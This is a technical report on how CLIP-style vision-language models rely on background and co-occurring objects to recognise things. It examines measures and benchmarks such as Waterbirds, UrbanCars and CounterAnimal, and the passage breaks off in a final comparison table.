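# Background and co-occurrence shortcuts in CLIP-style models, and whether more or better data removes them

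## How CLIP recognises objects and how a background can mislead it

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI released in 2021. It learned from 400 million internet images, each paired with its accompanying text. Most earlier image classifiers learned from a fixed list of labels, typically the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of hand-labelled photographs. CLIP instead lets a user type in category names and picks the one that best fits the picture. Other groups have since built similar models, including the open-source OpenCLIP models and Google's SigLIP. This report calls all of these models, including CLIP, "CLIP-style models".

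CLIP-style models can name many kinds of objects, but it is less clear which parts of an image they rely on. Photographs of polar bears usually contain snow, so a model could identify many of them correctly by learning to recognise the snow, and nobody would notice until they tested it on a polar bear standing on grass. How often CLIP-style models do this, and whether more or better data prevents it, are empirical questions.

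### Learning from captions

A CLIP-style model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a vector with the same number of entries. These vectors are called embeddings. The model scales each one to length 1 and compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

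Training is a matching game. In OpenAI's *CLIP*, the post that announced the model, the company describes the task: given an image, work out which of 32,768 randomly sampled texts really came with it. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, give the loss (the quantity that training drives down) for a batch of N images and their N captions. In slightly shorter notation it is

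$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\,\ln\frac{\exp(s_{nn}/T)}{\sum_{k}\exp(s_{nk}/T)} + \ln\frac{\exp(s_{nn}/T)}{\sum_{k}\exp(s_{kn}/T)}\,\right]$$

Here s with subscripts n and k is the cosine similarity between image n and caption k, so the subscripts are equal for a true pair. T is a small number that magnifies differences in similarity. The first fraction compares an image with every caption in the batch and gives the share assigned to the correct caption. The penalty is about 0.01 when that share is 0.99 and about 0.69 when it is 0.5. The second fraction does the same for a caption, comparing it with every image in the batch.

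So the loss rewards the use of anything in a picture that helps to tell its caption apart from the others in the batch. The formula does not refer to objects. Suppose one caption in a batch is about a polar bear and the rest are about shoes, kitchens and cars. The model can use the snow to match the picture to its caption nearly as well as it can use the bear. The bear itself starts to matter when another caption in the batch also fits a snowy scene, such as one about a skier.

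Unlike CLIP, SigLIP applies a sigmoid loss to each image–caption pair, which amounts to a separate yes-or-no decision about whether the two belong together (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026, *The Margin Knows the Background*). Snow in the background helps with that decision too.

What a model can learn this way depends on which pictures and captions it gets. A few training sets come up again and again, and Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, describe most of them in an audit of 194 released models:

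- **OpenAI's 400 million pairs** trained the original CLIP, and the company has never published them.
- **LAION-400M** is an open imitation of that set, made from the public web archive Common Crawl by dropping pairs whose image and text had a CLIP similarity below 0.3.
- **LAION-2B** is a larger set from the same project, about two billion pairs with similarly loose filtering.
- **CommonPool** is a series of unfiltered pools of web pairs, from 13 million up to 12.8 billion.
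- **DataComp** sets are filtered selections from those pools.
- **DFN** sets (2 and 5 billion pairs) contain what a "data filtering network", a model trained to score image–text pairs, kept from large web crawls.
- **MetaCLIP** sets are selections from Common Crawl, balanced by topic to resemble OpenAI's unpublished data.
- **WebLI** is Google's collection of 10 billion pairs in 109 languages, the training data for SigLIP.

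### Naming an object without further training

Once trained, the model can classify images into categories without having been trained on labelled examples of them, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one prompt per category, such as "a photo of a polar bear", and the text encoder turns each prompt into an embedding. The model chooses the category whose prompt embedding is most similar to the image's embedding.

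An invented example shows how close the scores of competing prompts can be. The model compares three prompts with a photograph of a polar bear on snow, then with the same bear placed on grass. OpenAI's CLIP multiplies each similarity score by 100, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the results into probabilities that add up to 100%.

| Prompt | Similarity, bear on snow | Probability | Similarity, bear on grass | Probability |
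|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a polar bear" | 0.28 | 88% | 0.26 | 27% |
| "a photo of a brown bear" | 0.26 | 12% | 0.27 | 72% |
| "a photo of a sheep" | 0.21 | under 1% | 0.23 | 1% |

The bear has not changed, but the image's similarity to the right prompt fell by 0.02 and its similarity to a wrong one rose by 0.01, which was enough to change the answer. The embedding describes the whole picture, so the grass affects the score in every row. Real models also show this effect. When Sahoo and colleagues compared images of the same bird on different backgrounds, the background shifted the gap between the top two scores.

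The probabilities also depend on which prompts the model is given. Without the "brown bear" prompt, CLIP again labels the bear on grass a polar bear, with about 95% probability. A test with two categories and a test with a thousand can therefore give very different impressions of the same model.

### When context is evidence and when it is a mistake

Backgrounds carry real information about objects, so there is little reason to want a model that ignores them altogether. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) removed the objects from ImageNet photographs, filled in the holes, and asked six models to name what had been there. The models were right 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 categories. When the objects were instead placed on plain or noisy backgrounds, accuracy fell by 12 to 16 percentage points. Some of that loss may come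 from the cutting out, since a bear on a black rectangle is itself a strange picture. The researchers also pasted objects into scenes that belonged to other categories, and accuracy fell as the object and the scene became less related, for CLIP as well as the other models.

When an animal is blurry or half-hidden, it is reasonable to use the scene to identify it. Most bears on grass are brown bears, so a bear-shaped smudge on grass is probably a brown bear. One could argue more generally that a model that relies on context is just choosing the most likely answer. Doing so raises its overall accuracy if the images it is used on have the same mix of animals and places as its training data.

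Background can mislead a model even when the animal is clearly visible. The animal's shape and coat are then enough to identify it, and a model that gives the wrong answer because of the grass has let weak evidence outweigh strong evidence. How often an animal appears against a given background also varies from place to place. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives an example from a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For cows on a beach, the top labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow", and in one case no label named an animal. High average accuracy would be little help to a user whose cows graze by the sea.

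A model uses a background shortcut when it identifies an object partly by the scene around it, in a way that fails when the object appears without its usual scene. In a co-occurrence shortcut, the misleading cue is another object. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) lists several co-occurrence shortcuts in one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models. The largest effect it lists is for pacifiers, which the model confused with the class "water bottle". Its accuracy differed by 62.1 percentage points between pictures with and without a baby. For erasers, the cue was a hand, and the difference was 18.5 points.

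### Measuring the damage

An overall accuracy figure can hide all this, because unusual pairings are rare. The usual remedy is to divide the test images into groups, where a group is all the images that share a class and a context. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, did this for Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, which gives four groups. A conventionally trained network scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. That second number is worst-group accuracy:

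$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ \frac{\text{correct answers in group } g}{\text{images in group } g}$$

Worst-group accuracy can be low even when a model does not exploit the misleading cue. Researchers often treat it as a direct measure of shortcuts, however, and according to *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, it will be high if a model does not exploit the cue. Two invented models, compared on four groups of equal size, provide a counterexample.

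| Group | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 95% | 95% |
| Landbirds on water | 95% | 55% |
| Waterbirds on water | 55% | 95% |
| Waterbirds on land | 55% | 55% |
| Average | 75% | 75% |
| Worst group | 55% | 55% |

Models A and B have the same average and worst-group accuracy, but only Model B has a background problem. Moving a bird to the wrong background lowers Model B's accuracy by 40 points. Model A predicts "landbird" too often, and it makes that mistake equally often on water and on land. Telling the two models apart requires comparing accuracy on the same class across backgrounds.

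Model A is realistic. For *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (2022), Wang, Wu and colleagues ran CLIP on 1.3 million ImageNet pictures, with roughly equal numbers in each class. CLIP put more than 3,500 of them into a single class, about three times as many as belonged there. They attributed much of this imbalance to classes that look alike, since the classes CLIP chose least often tended to have close neighbours. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Vision Models by Label-Free Prompt Distribution Learning and Bias Correcting* (2024) offers another explanation, that the model favours concepts that are far more common than others in web data. Prompt wording can matter too, and OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that CLIP was sensitive to it. None of these causes depends on the background. Zero-shot models are especially prone to this imbalance because nobody has adjusted them to the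 two or three categories in the test.

A second measure avoids most of this confusion by keeping the animal fixed. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a collection of wildlife photographs. The researchers sorted each animal's photographs by background, then kept the background where a reference CLIP model scored highest (the easy group) and the one where it scored lowest (the hard group). The easy–hard gap is the difference in accuracy between the two. For polar bears, the reference model scored 97.62% on snow and 70.91% on grass, a gap of 26.7 points. A general tendency not to answer "polar bear" would lower accuracy in both groups, so it could not produce such a gap by itself. However, the groups contain different photographs, which may differ in more than the background.

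The third measure deals with the fact that better models tend to do better on everything. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ask the reader to imagine two models. One scores 80% on an ordinary test and 75% on a shifted test, meaning one whose pictures come from a different source or setting. The other scores 90% and 76%. The second wins on the shifted test, but it lost 14 points on the way there and the first lost only 5. To separate robustness from general ability, they plotted many standard models, fitted a trend line β that predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy, and defined effective robustness as the distance above the line:

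$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}})$$

If the line predicts 70% accuracy on the shifted test for a model with 80% ordinary accuracy, and the model gets 75%, its effective robustness is 5 percentage points. This figure depends on which models the line was fitted to and on how the two tests differ. A model can be far above the line for one kind of shift and on or below it for another.

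### The problem before CLIP, and the hope that CLIP had solved it

Background bias was well known before anyone trained on web captions at this scale. Beery and colleagues used pictures from camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras that stay in one place, at 20 sites in the American Southwest. Their classifier got 19.06% of the animals wrong at sites it had seen in training and 41.04% wrong at new sites in the same region. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new sites was still more than twice as high. That suggests the background was not the only cause, since lighting and cameras can also differ between sites.

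Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of the background more cleanly in *Noise or Signal*. They cut objects out of ImageNet pictures in nine broad classes (dog, bird, fish and so on) and pasted them onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random one. Models trained on ImageNet lost 6 to 14 points of accuracy when the background was random. Both versions involved pasting, so clumsy edges could not explain the drop. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found a background that made a classifier name the background's class instead of the object's.

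Two of their other results were encouraging. More accurate models tended to depend less on backgrounds, and a model trained on pictures with random backgrounds scored 17.3 points higher on such pictures than one trained on the originals, though it was less accurate on normal photographs. Training data can therefore weaken the shortcut, at least when it is deliberately built to break the usual pairings of object and background. Perhaps billions of pictures from the web would have the same effect without that design, because they show objects in so many settings.

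Taori and colleagues found some support for this. Among 204 ImageNet models, only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts. The gains were modest. Some of the best cases gained one or two points of effective robustness, and one model trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

CLIP brought larger gains. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), OpenAI's paper on the model, compared it with a standard ImageNet network that had the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.2%. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in varied settings, the standard network scored 32.6% and CLIP scored 72.3%. On ImageNet-A the scores were 2.7% and 77.1%, but this comparison favours CLIP because ImageNet-A consists of pictures selected because a similar ImageNet network got them wrong. CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet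 and accuracy on its shifted versions.

OpenAI suggested that a model trained on a benchmark's own pictures can "cheat" by learning that benchmark's quirks, which zero-shot CLIP can't do because it isn't trained on those pictures. To test this, the company fitted a simple classifier to ImageNet on top of CLIP's embeddings. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven robustness datasets did not improve.

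This argument covers only the quirks specific to ImageNet, not those it shares with the web. OpenAI's researchers warned in a footnote to the paper that a zero-shot model can still exploit misleading correlations present in both its training data and the test. The association of polar bears with snow is one such correlation. Wang, Lin and colleagues later raised a second objection, that people had built the shifted versions of ImageNet mainly to expose the weaknesses of ImageNet models. A model that had learned different weaknesses from web captions could do very well on them.

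## Zero-shot tests on pasted backgrounds

Most tests of CLIP-style models on objects pasted onto new backgrounds use Waterbirds or UrbanCars. On both datasets, the models make more mistakes when the background doesn't match the object. It is hard to determine how many more, because published scores for what appears to be the same model on the same images can differ by 30 percentage points.

### Building the test pictures

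Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds from CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a land or water scene. They labeled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds.

In the training pictures, 95% of the birds appear on the background that matches their class, so a network trained on them can score well just by telling water from land. That strategy fails on the 5,794 test pictures, where each class appears equally often on both backgrounds. A zero-shot test doesn't use the training pictures, so any effect of the background must come from what the model learned from web images and captions.

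UrbanCars adds a second cue, an extra object, to the background. Each picture combines a car cut out of a photograph in the Stanford Cars dataset with a city or countryside scene and an object that suggests one of those places, such as a traffic light or fire hydrant for the city or a cow for the country. The cars are either "urban", such as sedans, or "country", such as pickup trucks. With two options each for car, background and object, there are eight groups. In the hardest groups, the background and object both suggest the wrong class, as with a pickup truck on a city street beside a traffic light. Researchers can therefore compare a background shortcut with a co-occurrence shortcut on the same cars.

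### What the wrong background costs

Most papers report only average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues, 2022) reports all four group scores for OpenAI's CLIP, so readers can easily calculate the effect of the background within each class.

| Class | Usual background | Wrong background | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
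| Waterbirds | 88.3% (water) | 70.1% (land) | 18.2 points |
| Landbirds | 99.1% (land) | 90.5% (water) | 8.6 points |

The wrong background lowered accuracy by 13.4 points on average. The smaller drop for landbirds is a little misleading, because CLIP rarely misclassified them over land. Its error rate on them rose about tenfold, from 0.9% over land to 9.5% over water.

The table also shows a general bias towards "landbird". Averaged over the two backgrounds, CLIP got 94.8% of landbirds and 79.2% of waterbirds right. Because of this bias, the worst group's accuracy would be about 79% even if the background had no effect.

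Ranasinghe and colleagues also trained their own CLIP model on 12 million image–text pairs. Its accuracy on waterbirds fell from 80.2% on water to 48.1% on land, and its accuracy on landbirds fell from 71.7% on land to 38.8% on water. OpenAI's model, trained on over 30 times as many pairs, lost much less accuracy. This is weak evidence that more data weakens the shortcut, because the two models also differ in their text encoders and in the source of their data.

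The same researchers then trained a new model, CLIPpy, on the same 12 million pairs, starting from an image encoder already trained on unlabelled ImageNet pictures. For each entry in its image embedding, CLIPpy took the largest value found anywhere in the picture, whereas the ordinary model used a single summary of the whole picture. The wrong background lowered CLIPpy's accuracy by only 2.0 points for waterbirds and 4.1 for landbirds, less than it lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's model.

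Some of that gain may come from the scoring. Ranasinghe and colleagues classified each location in the picture as waterbird, landbird or background, and ignored the background locations when choosing the final answer. This favours a model that can locate the bird. Ordinary CLIP models locate objects poorly, and in the researchers' examples they labelled the whole picture with its main object. Still, both models had the same amount of data, so something else must explain the difference.

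Two later papers cover more models but don't report the four group scores. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP with four backbones. The backbone is the architecture and size of the image encoder. In "ViT-B/32", ViT stands for vision transformer, B for the base size (L and H are larger), and 32 for the width in pixels of the square patches the model divides the image into. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) tested SigLIP 2, the successor to Google's SigLIP, and a CLIP model trained on LAION data.

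| Model | Average | Worst group | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 64.9% | 34.6% | Peng and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 77.2% | 50.9% | Peng and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.7% | 52.5% | Peng and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 77.6% | 41.3% | Peng and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (LAION) | 74.5% | 51.3% | Zaazou and Thomas |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 72.4% | 50.9% | Zaazou and Thomas |

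Bigger models did not reliably do better. The largest, ViT-H/14, had the highest average accuracy but the second-lowest worst-group accuracy. OpenAI never released a model of that size, so ViT-H/14 must have been trained on different data from OpenAI's models. SigLIP 2 did no better than the LAION model, although Google trained it on 10 billion pairs. The clearest improvement was from ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16, which is the same size but uses smaller image patches. These figures don't separate the effect of the background from a model's tendency to favor one class.

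Peng and colleagues' results on UrbanCars roughly separate the effect of the background from that of the extra object. CLIP ViT-B/16 got 82.0% right when both cues matched the car. Accuracy fell by 44.8 points to 37.2% with the wrong background, and by 12.0 points to 70.0% with the wrong extra object. Each score pools urban and country cars, so a general lean towards one class should affect all three about equally. With two possible answers, 37.2% is worse than guessing, which means that the background usually determined the answer.

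### Why scores for the same model disagree

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 83.6% on Waterbirds for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. Peng and colleagues reported 52.5% for CLIP with the same backbone. For CLIP's ResNet-50, an older type of image encoder, Rubinstein and colleagues reported 72.9%, while *SAGE* (2025), a paper about choosing prompts, gives figures between 41.3% and 48.4%. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives an even lower figure of 31.5% for zero-shot CLIP, with an average accuracy of only 60.0%.

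The choice of class names probably explains much of this. Rubinstein and colleagues wrote one prompt for each species in CUB, instead of using the words "waterbird" and "landbird". They found the species that best matched the picture, then checked whether it was a waterbird or a landbird, so a model that mistakes a gull for a tern is still scored as correct. Ranasinghe and colleagues also used species names, averaging over the names in each class.

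Species names are likely to work better as prompts than "landbird" and "waterbird". Few captions contain the word "landbird", so a model has had little chance to learn what one looks like. "Waterbird" contains the word "water", so it may match a picture of a lake well whatever bird is in front. The dataset also classes several kingfishers and two species of waterthrush as landbirds, although they live beside water. A model that calls a kingfisher on a river a waterbird is therefore marked wrong for an understandable mistake. Prompts that name the species, such as "belted kingfisher", avoid this problem.

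Peng and colleagues tested the effect of wording more cleanly by trying different prompts with the same image encoders. Some prompts came from PerceptionCLIP, a method whose prompts describe the setting as well as the object. The worst-group scores on Waterbirds were as follows.

| Backbone | Standard prompts | Broad description of setting | Finer description of setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 34.6% | 57.3% | 46.1% |
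| ViT-B/16 | 50.9% | 55.5% | 66.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 52.5% | 70.7% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | 41.3% | 45.0% | 66.8% |

Changing only the prompt wording moved these scores by up to 26 points and changed the ranking of the models. ViT-H/14 scored well below ViT-B/16 with standard prompts but matched it with the finer descriptions. ViT-B/32 did worse with the finer descriptions than with the broad ones, although the finer ones helped the other three models most.

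According to Peng and colleagues, a prompt such as "a photo of a waterbird" leaves the setting open, and the model in effect fills it in with the settings that were common in its training data. Naming the setting helps because it leaves less to fill in. But a vague or wrong description cancels only part of the bias and can add some of its own. Prompt wording also varies from paper to paper. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) uses prompts written by GPT-4, such as "A photo of a landbird in forest" and "A photo of a waterbird in lake".

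Other choices may add to the spread in results. Ranasinghe and colleagues tested their own models at 448 pixels, twice the training width, though for CLIPpy the effect of the background stayed at about 4 points over a broad range of resolutions. Researchers can also rebuild Waterbirds from its source images, and the birds in a rebuilt copy may differ in size or position from those in the original.

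The background can still mislead a model that has good prompts. Prompts can raise the worst-group score by correcting the model's lean towards one class, without changing the background shortcut. Ranasinghe and colleagues used species names and still found that their own CLIP model lost 32 points on the wrong background. On UrbanCars, the PerceptionCLIP prompts raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on the wrong background from 37.2% to 46.4% at best. With those prompts, accuracy was 79.6% when both cues were in place, so the wrong background still lowered it by 33 points.

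### Two very different scores on UrbanCars

The disagreement over UrbanCars is even wider. Rubinstein and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 87.2% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which would suggest that the two cues hardly affect it. In their 2026 audit, Sarridis and colleagues got an average of 48.7% for OpenAI's models, with 51.2% for ViT-B/16 and 29.6% for ViT-B/32. They do not list ViT-L/14 separately, but 87.2% would be about two and a half standard deviations above their average.

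A better backbone is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Rubinstein and colleagues also tested CLIP's ResNet-50, which is weaker than ViT-B/16 by most measures, and it scored 64.8%, 13.6 points more than ViT-B/16 did in the audit.

Rubinstein and colleagues used the names of the individual car models in Stanford Cars as prompts and then sorted the winning name into "urban" or "country", as they had done with the birds. Sarridis and colleagues instead used the template "a photo of a {type} car" with three urban types (compact, sports and sedan) and three country types (truck, jeep and pickup). They chose these words to keep the setting out of the prompts, because "a photo of an urban car" would match a city street whatever car was on it.

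The six words may still be associated with particular settings. Captions that mention a pickup or a jeep probably accompany images of dirt roads and farms more often than captions that mention a sedan, so a rural background would favour the country prompts. The name of a particular car model is more closely tied to what the car looks like. Also, few people write "a photo of a truck car". Some of the audit's low scores may therefore be due to the words, and running both sets of prompts on the same model would test this.

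Sarridis and colleagues also repeated the audit with 80 templates, including "a bad photo of the {class}" and "a sculpture of the {class}", and the broad relationships between robustness, model size and amount of data stayed similar. This makes their comparisons between models more trustworthy, but it does less for the absolute scores, because a new template changes the words around the name of the car type, not the name itself. For both UrbanCars and Waterbirds, it is safer to compare models within one paper than across papers.

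### Is Waterbirds a fair test?

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) argue in *SpurLens* that Waterbirds is a poor test for models used without further training. The dataset is designed to teach models a correlation during training, but a zero-shot model is never trained on it. The pictures are also artificial, so a model may get them wrong because they look strange, regardless of the background. The paper is about multimodal chat models, which answer questions about images, but these objections apply equally to CLIP-style models.

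The first objection is correct about the purpose of Waterbirds, but a zero-shot gap is more interesting because nobody planted the correlation in CLIP's training data. The objection does rule out comparing zero-shot scores with those of networks trained on Waterbirds, because the planted correlation can greatly affect scores. When Zaazou and Thomas trained a simple classifier on CLIP's embeddings, using only birds on their usual backgrounds, it scored 24.5% on its worst group, compared with 51.3% for the same CLIP model zero-shot.

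Pasting alone can't explain the gap, because every group consists of cut-outs, as in Xiao and colleagues' test. The artificial look could still explain part of it, since an albatross in a forest may look stranger than one over the sea if the light and scale are wrong. But the cut-out birds are easy enough to recognise without the scene. When Rubinstein and colleagues used exact outlines of the birds to replace the background with plain grey, ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy rose from 83.6% to 96.7%, although they also cropped the pictures, which made the birds larger.

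A grey background would still leave some doubt, because a photograph of a lake may already have ducks in it. "Waterbird" then reasonably describes the picture even if the pasted bird is a sparrow, and removing the lake also removes the ducks.

Despite their objections, Hosseini and colleagues tested three chat models on Waterbirds. In the prompt, they defined "waterbird" by listing the kinds of birds that count, then asked whether the image contained one.

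| Model | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 94.6% | 81.4% | 96.0% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.2 | 94.3% | 79.9% | 70.9% | 39.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 59.3% | 13.2% | 99.8% | 77.4% |

All three models did worse on the wrong background, by between 13 and 46 points, and the researchers took this as a clear sign of shortcuts. These are not CLIP-style models, so the sizes of the gaps don't carry over to CLIP. The result still weakens the idea that models fail only because a word is unfamiliar, since the prompt explained the word. LLaVA also shows how a bias toward one answer can combine with a background effect. It rarely answered that there was a waterbird, and almost never did when the background was land.

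*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) examined published scores for 22 training methods, most of them designed to reduce shortcuts, and found that which methods work often depends on the benchmark. The best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different contexts. If both benchmarks measure resistance to shortcuts, at least one of them seems to measure it badly.

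Bell and colleagues' answer is that the benchmarks measure different things. To show this, they estimated how much of each benchmark's difficulty comes from the misleading correlation. They trained one network in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on the rare groups, so that relying on the shortcut no longer paid off. Then they compared how much probability the two networks gave to the correct answers in the worst group:

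$$K = \log\frac{P(\text{correct labels in worst group} \mid \text{reweighted network})}{P(\text{correct labels in worst group} \mid \text{ordinary network})}$$

A large K means that the worst group became much easier once training discouraged the shortcut, so the shortcut must have caused much of the difficulty. Waterbirds has a K of 1.32. When the researchers made the shortcut less useful by adding noise to the backgrounds, K fell, as expected. NICO++ has a K of −0.47, so reweighting made its worst group harder. Its pictures seem to be difficult for other reasons, so there is no particular reason to expect a method that removes shortcuts to do well on them.

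They then set three requirements for a good benchmark. Models trained the ordinary way should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree most with other benchmarks that have a similar K. Waterbirds met all three. On the third, it tied for the best score with Citybirds, a copy the researchers had made by replacing the land and water scenes with city and countryside ones. Including such a similar benchmark may have raised Waterbirds' agreement score. But the two do agree, since the best method on Citybirds scored 86.7% on Waterbirds, close to the top score of 87.0%. An ImageNet background benchmark, made from the unaltered pictures in Xiao and colleagues' nine-class set, met none of the requirements.

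This defence covers comparisons of training methods, which Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to make. Bell and colleagues did not test zero-shot models, and a benchmark that ranks training methods sensibly could still rank CLIP-style models badly, especially when changing the prompt alone can reorder them.

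## Animals photographed in usual and unusual places

CounterAnimal consists of unedited photographs, so it avoids the cut-out edges and odd lighting that raise doubts about Waterbirds. CLIP-style models still lose accuracy on it when an animal appears against a background other than the one where they recognize it most easily. Researchers disagree about how much of that loss comes from the background, because photographs of an animal in different places also differ in other ways.

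### Choosing the photographs

Wang and colleagues built the collection in four steps.

1. They searched iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife sightings, for animals named in ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They took the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each.
2. They removed photographs by hand if the label was wrong, the image was damaged, it showed more than one category, or the animal was mostly hidden or did not fill most of the picture.
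3. They labelled the background of each remaining photograph with one of 14 words, such as water, snow, grass, sky, tree, road or "human" (an animal in someone's hand, for example). They left out photographs whose background was hard to label.
4. They ran a reference model, CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, using the prompt "A photo of" followed by each of the 1,000 ImageNet names. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 points between its best background (the easy group) and its worst (the hard group).

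This left 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

"Easy" and "hard" therefore describe how one model scored, and the hard background need not be unusual. To check that it usually is, Wang and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a larger collection from the makers of LAION-400M, and counted backgrounds among the 100 images that best matched each animal's name. Polar bears appeared on snow 17 times and on grass once. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals in their table. Arctic foxes were an exception, with 23 images on snow and 26 on grass. The counts are small, and ranking images by how well they match a name may favour typical scenes.

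How often an animal appears on a background does not always explain the size of its accuracy gap. The search returned almost as many images of water snakes on the ground (29) as in water (34), but the reference model recognised 68.9% of them in water and only 1.2% on the ground. The name may partly explain this, because "a photo of a water snake" fits a picture of water, much as "waterbird" fits a picture of a lake.

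### What the models lose

The table gives the reference model's accuracy for seven of the animals. The last column gives the gap for OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which has the same architecture but different training data and was not used to choose the groups.

| Animal | Easy background | Hard background | Gap | Gap for OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | 97.62% (snow) | 70.91% (grass) | 26.7 | 6.4 |
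| Black swan | 93.63% (water) | 68.87% (ground) | 24.8 | 12.6 |
| Flamingo | 79.70% (water) | 55.45% (sky) | 24.3 | 46.6 |
| Vulture | 87.76% (sky) | 41.84% (tree) | 45.9 | 22.4 |
| Dung beetle | 56.92% (earth) | 17.02% (hand) | 39.9 | 31.4 |
| Water snake | 68.87% (water) | 1.23% (ground) | 67.6 | 64.3 |
| Beaver | 84.47% (water) | 67.00% (grass) | 17.5 | 0.8 |

OpenAI's model has much less trouble with polar bears on grass, the paper's leading example, than with flamingos in the sky. It recognised 93.6% of the bears on grass.

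Averaged over all the animals, all 28 CLIP-style models that Wang and colleagues tested did worse on the hard group. The gaps ranged from 6.56 to 30.18 points, and the reference model had the largest. Larger models and models trained on filtered data tended to have smaller gaps.

More surprisingly, 15 ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet often had smaller gaps than comparable CLIP-style models. Their gaps ranged from 7.65 to 20.31 points. An ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 lost 9.99 points, while OpenAI's ViT-B/16 lost 16.52.

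That comparison is slightly unfair to CLIP, because the ImageNet model was also more accurate on the easy group. The CLIP-style ViT-B/16 trained on DFN-2B is a closer match, with the same type of image encoder as the ImageNet model and almost the same accuracy on the easy group, 85.0%. On the hard group, the ImageNet model scored 75.0% and the CLIP-style model 70.6%. So a difference of about 4 points remains, even though CLIP was supposed to be more robust to new settings.

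### Whether the selection produced the contrast

Wang and colleagues concluded that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP-style models to the correlations in CounterAnimal. However, they chose the photo groups using a CLIP model's mistakes, which could make CLIP-style models look worse than they are.

Picking the best and worst backgrounds by accuracy produces a gap even when the background has no effect. Suppose a model recognises 60% of an animal's photographs wherever it appears, and there are five backgrounds with 100 photographs each. The score on each background then has a standard error of

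$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 4.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

The highest and lowest of five such scores differ by about 2.3 standard errors on average, or 11 points, so this imaginary animal would probably pass the 5-point threshold and enter the dataset. Some of its gap would carry over to other models. For example, if the photographs on grass happened to include more animals in awkward poses, most models would score lower on them.

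There are signs of this in the real data. The reference model recognised beavers better in water, but a ViT-B/16 trained on the same data recognised 75.7% of them in water and 85.0% on grass. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may have overfitted to the reference model for a few animals like this one.

The choice of prompt also affects the gap. When Wang and colleagues averaged OpenAI's 80 prompt templates instead of using a single prompt, the reference model's gap fell from 30.2 to 23.5 points. The gaps of the other two web-trained ViT-B/32 models, one trained on OpenAI's data and the other on LAION-2B, fell from about 24 to about 20. The reference model's gap was therefore about 6 points larger than theirs with the single prompt, but only about 3 points larger with the 80 templates. Wang and colleagues concluded that they had overfitted mainly to the prompt rather than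 to the model.

Neither check explains the contrast with ImageNet models. The most useful evidence about this contrast is in an appendix, where Wang and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 as the reference and called the result CounterAnimal-I.

| Backbone | Training data | Gap on CounterAnimal | Gap on CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 15.4 | 27.7 (reference) |
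| ResNet-50 | OpenAI's pairs | 23.3 | 18.3 |
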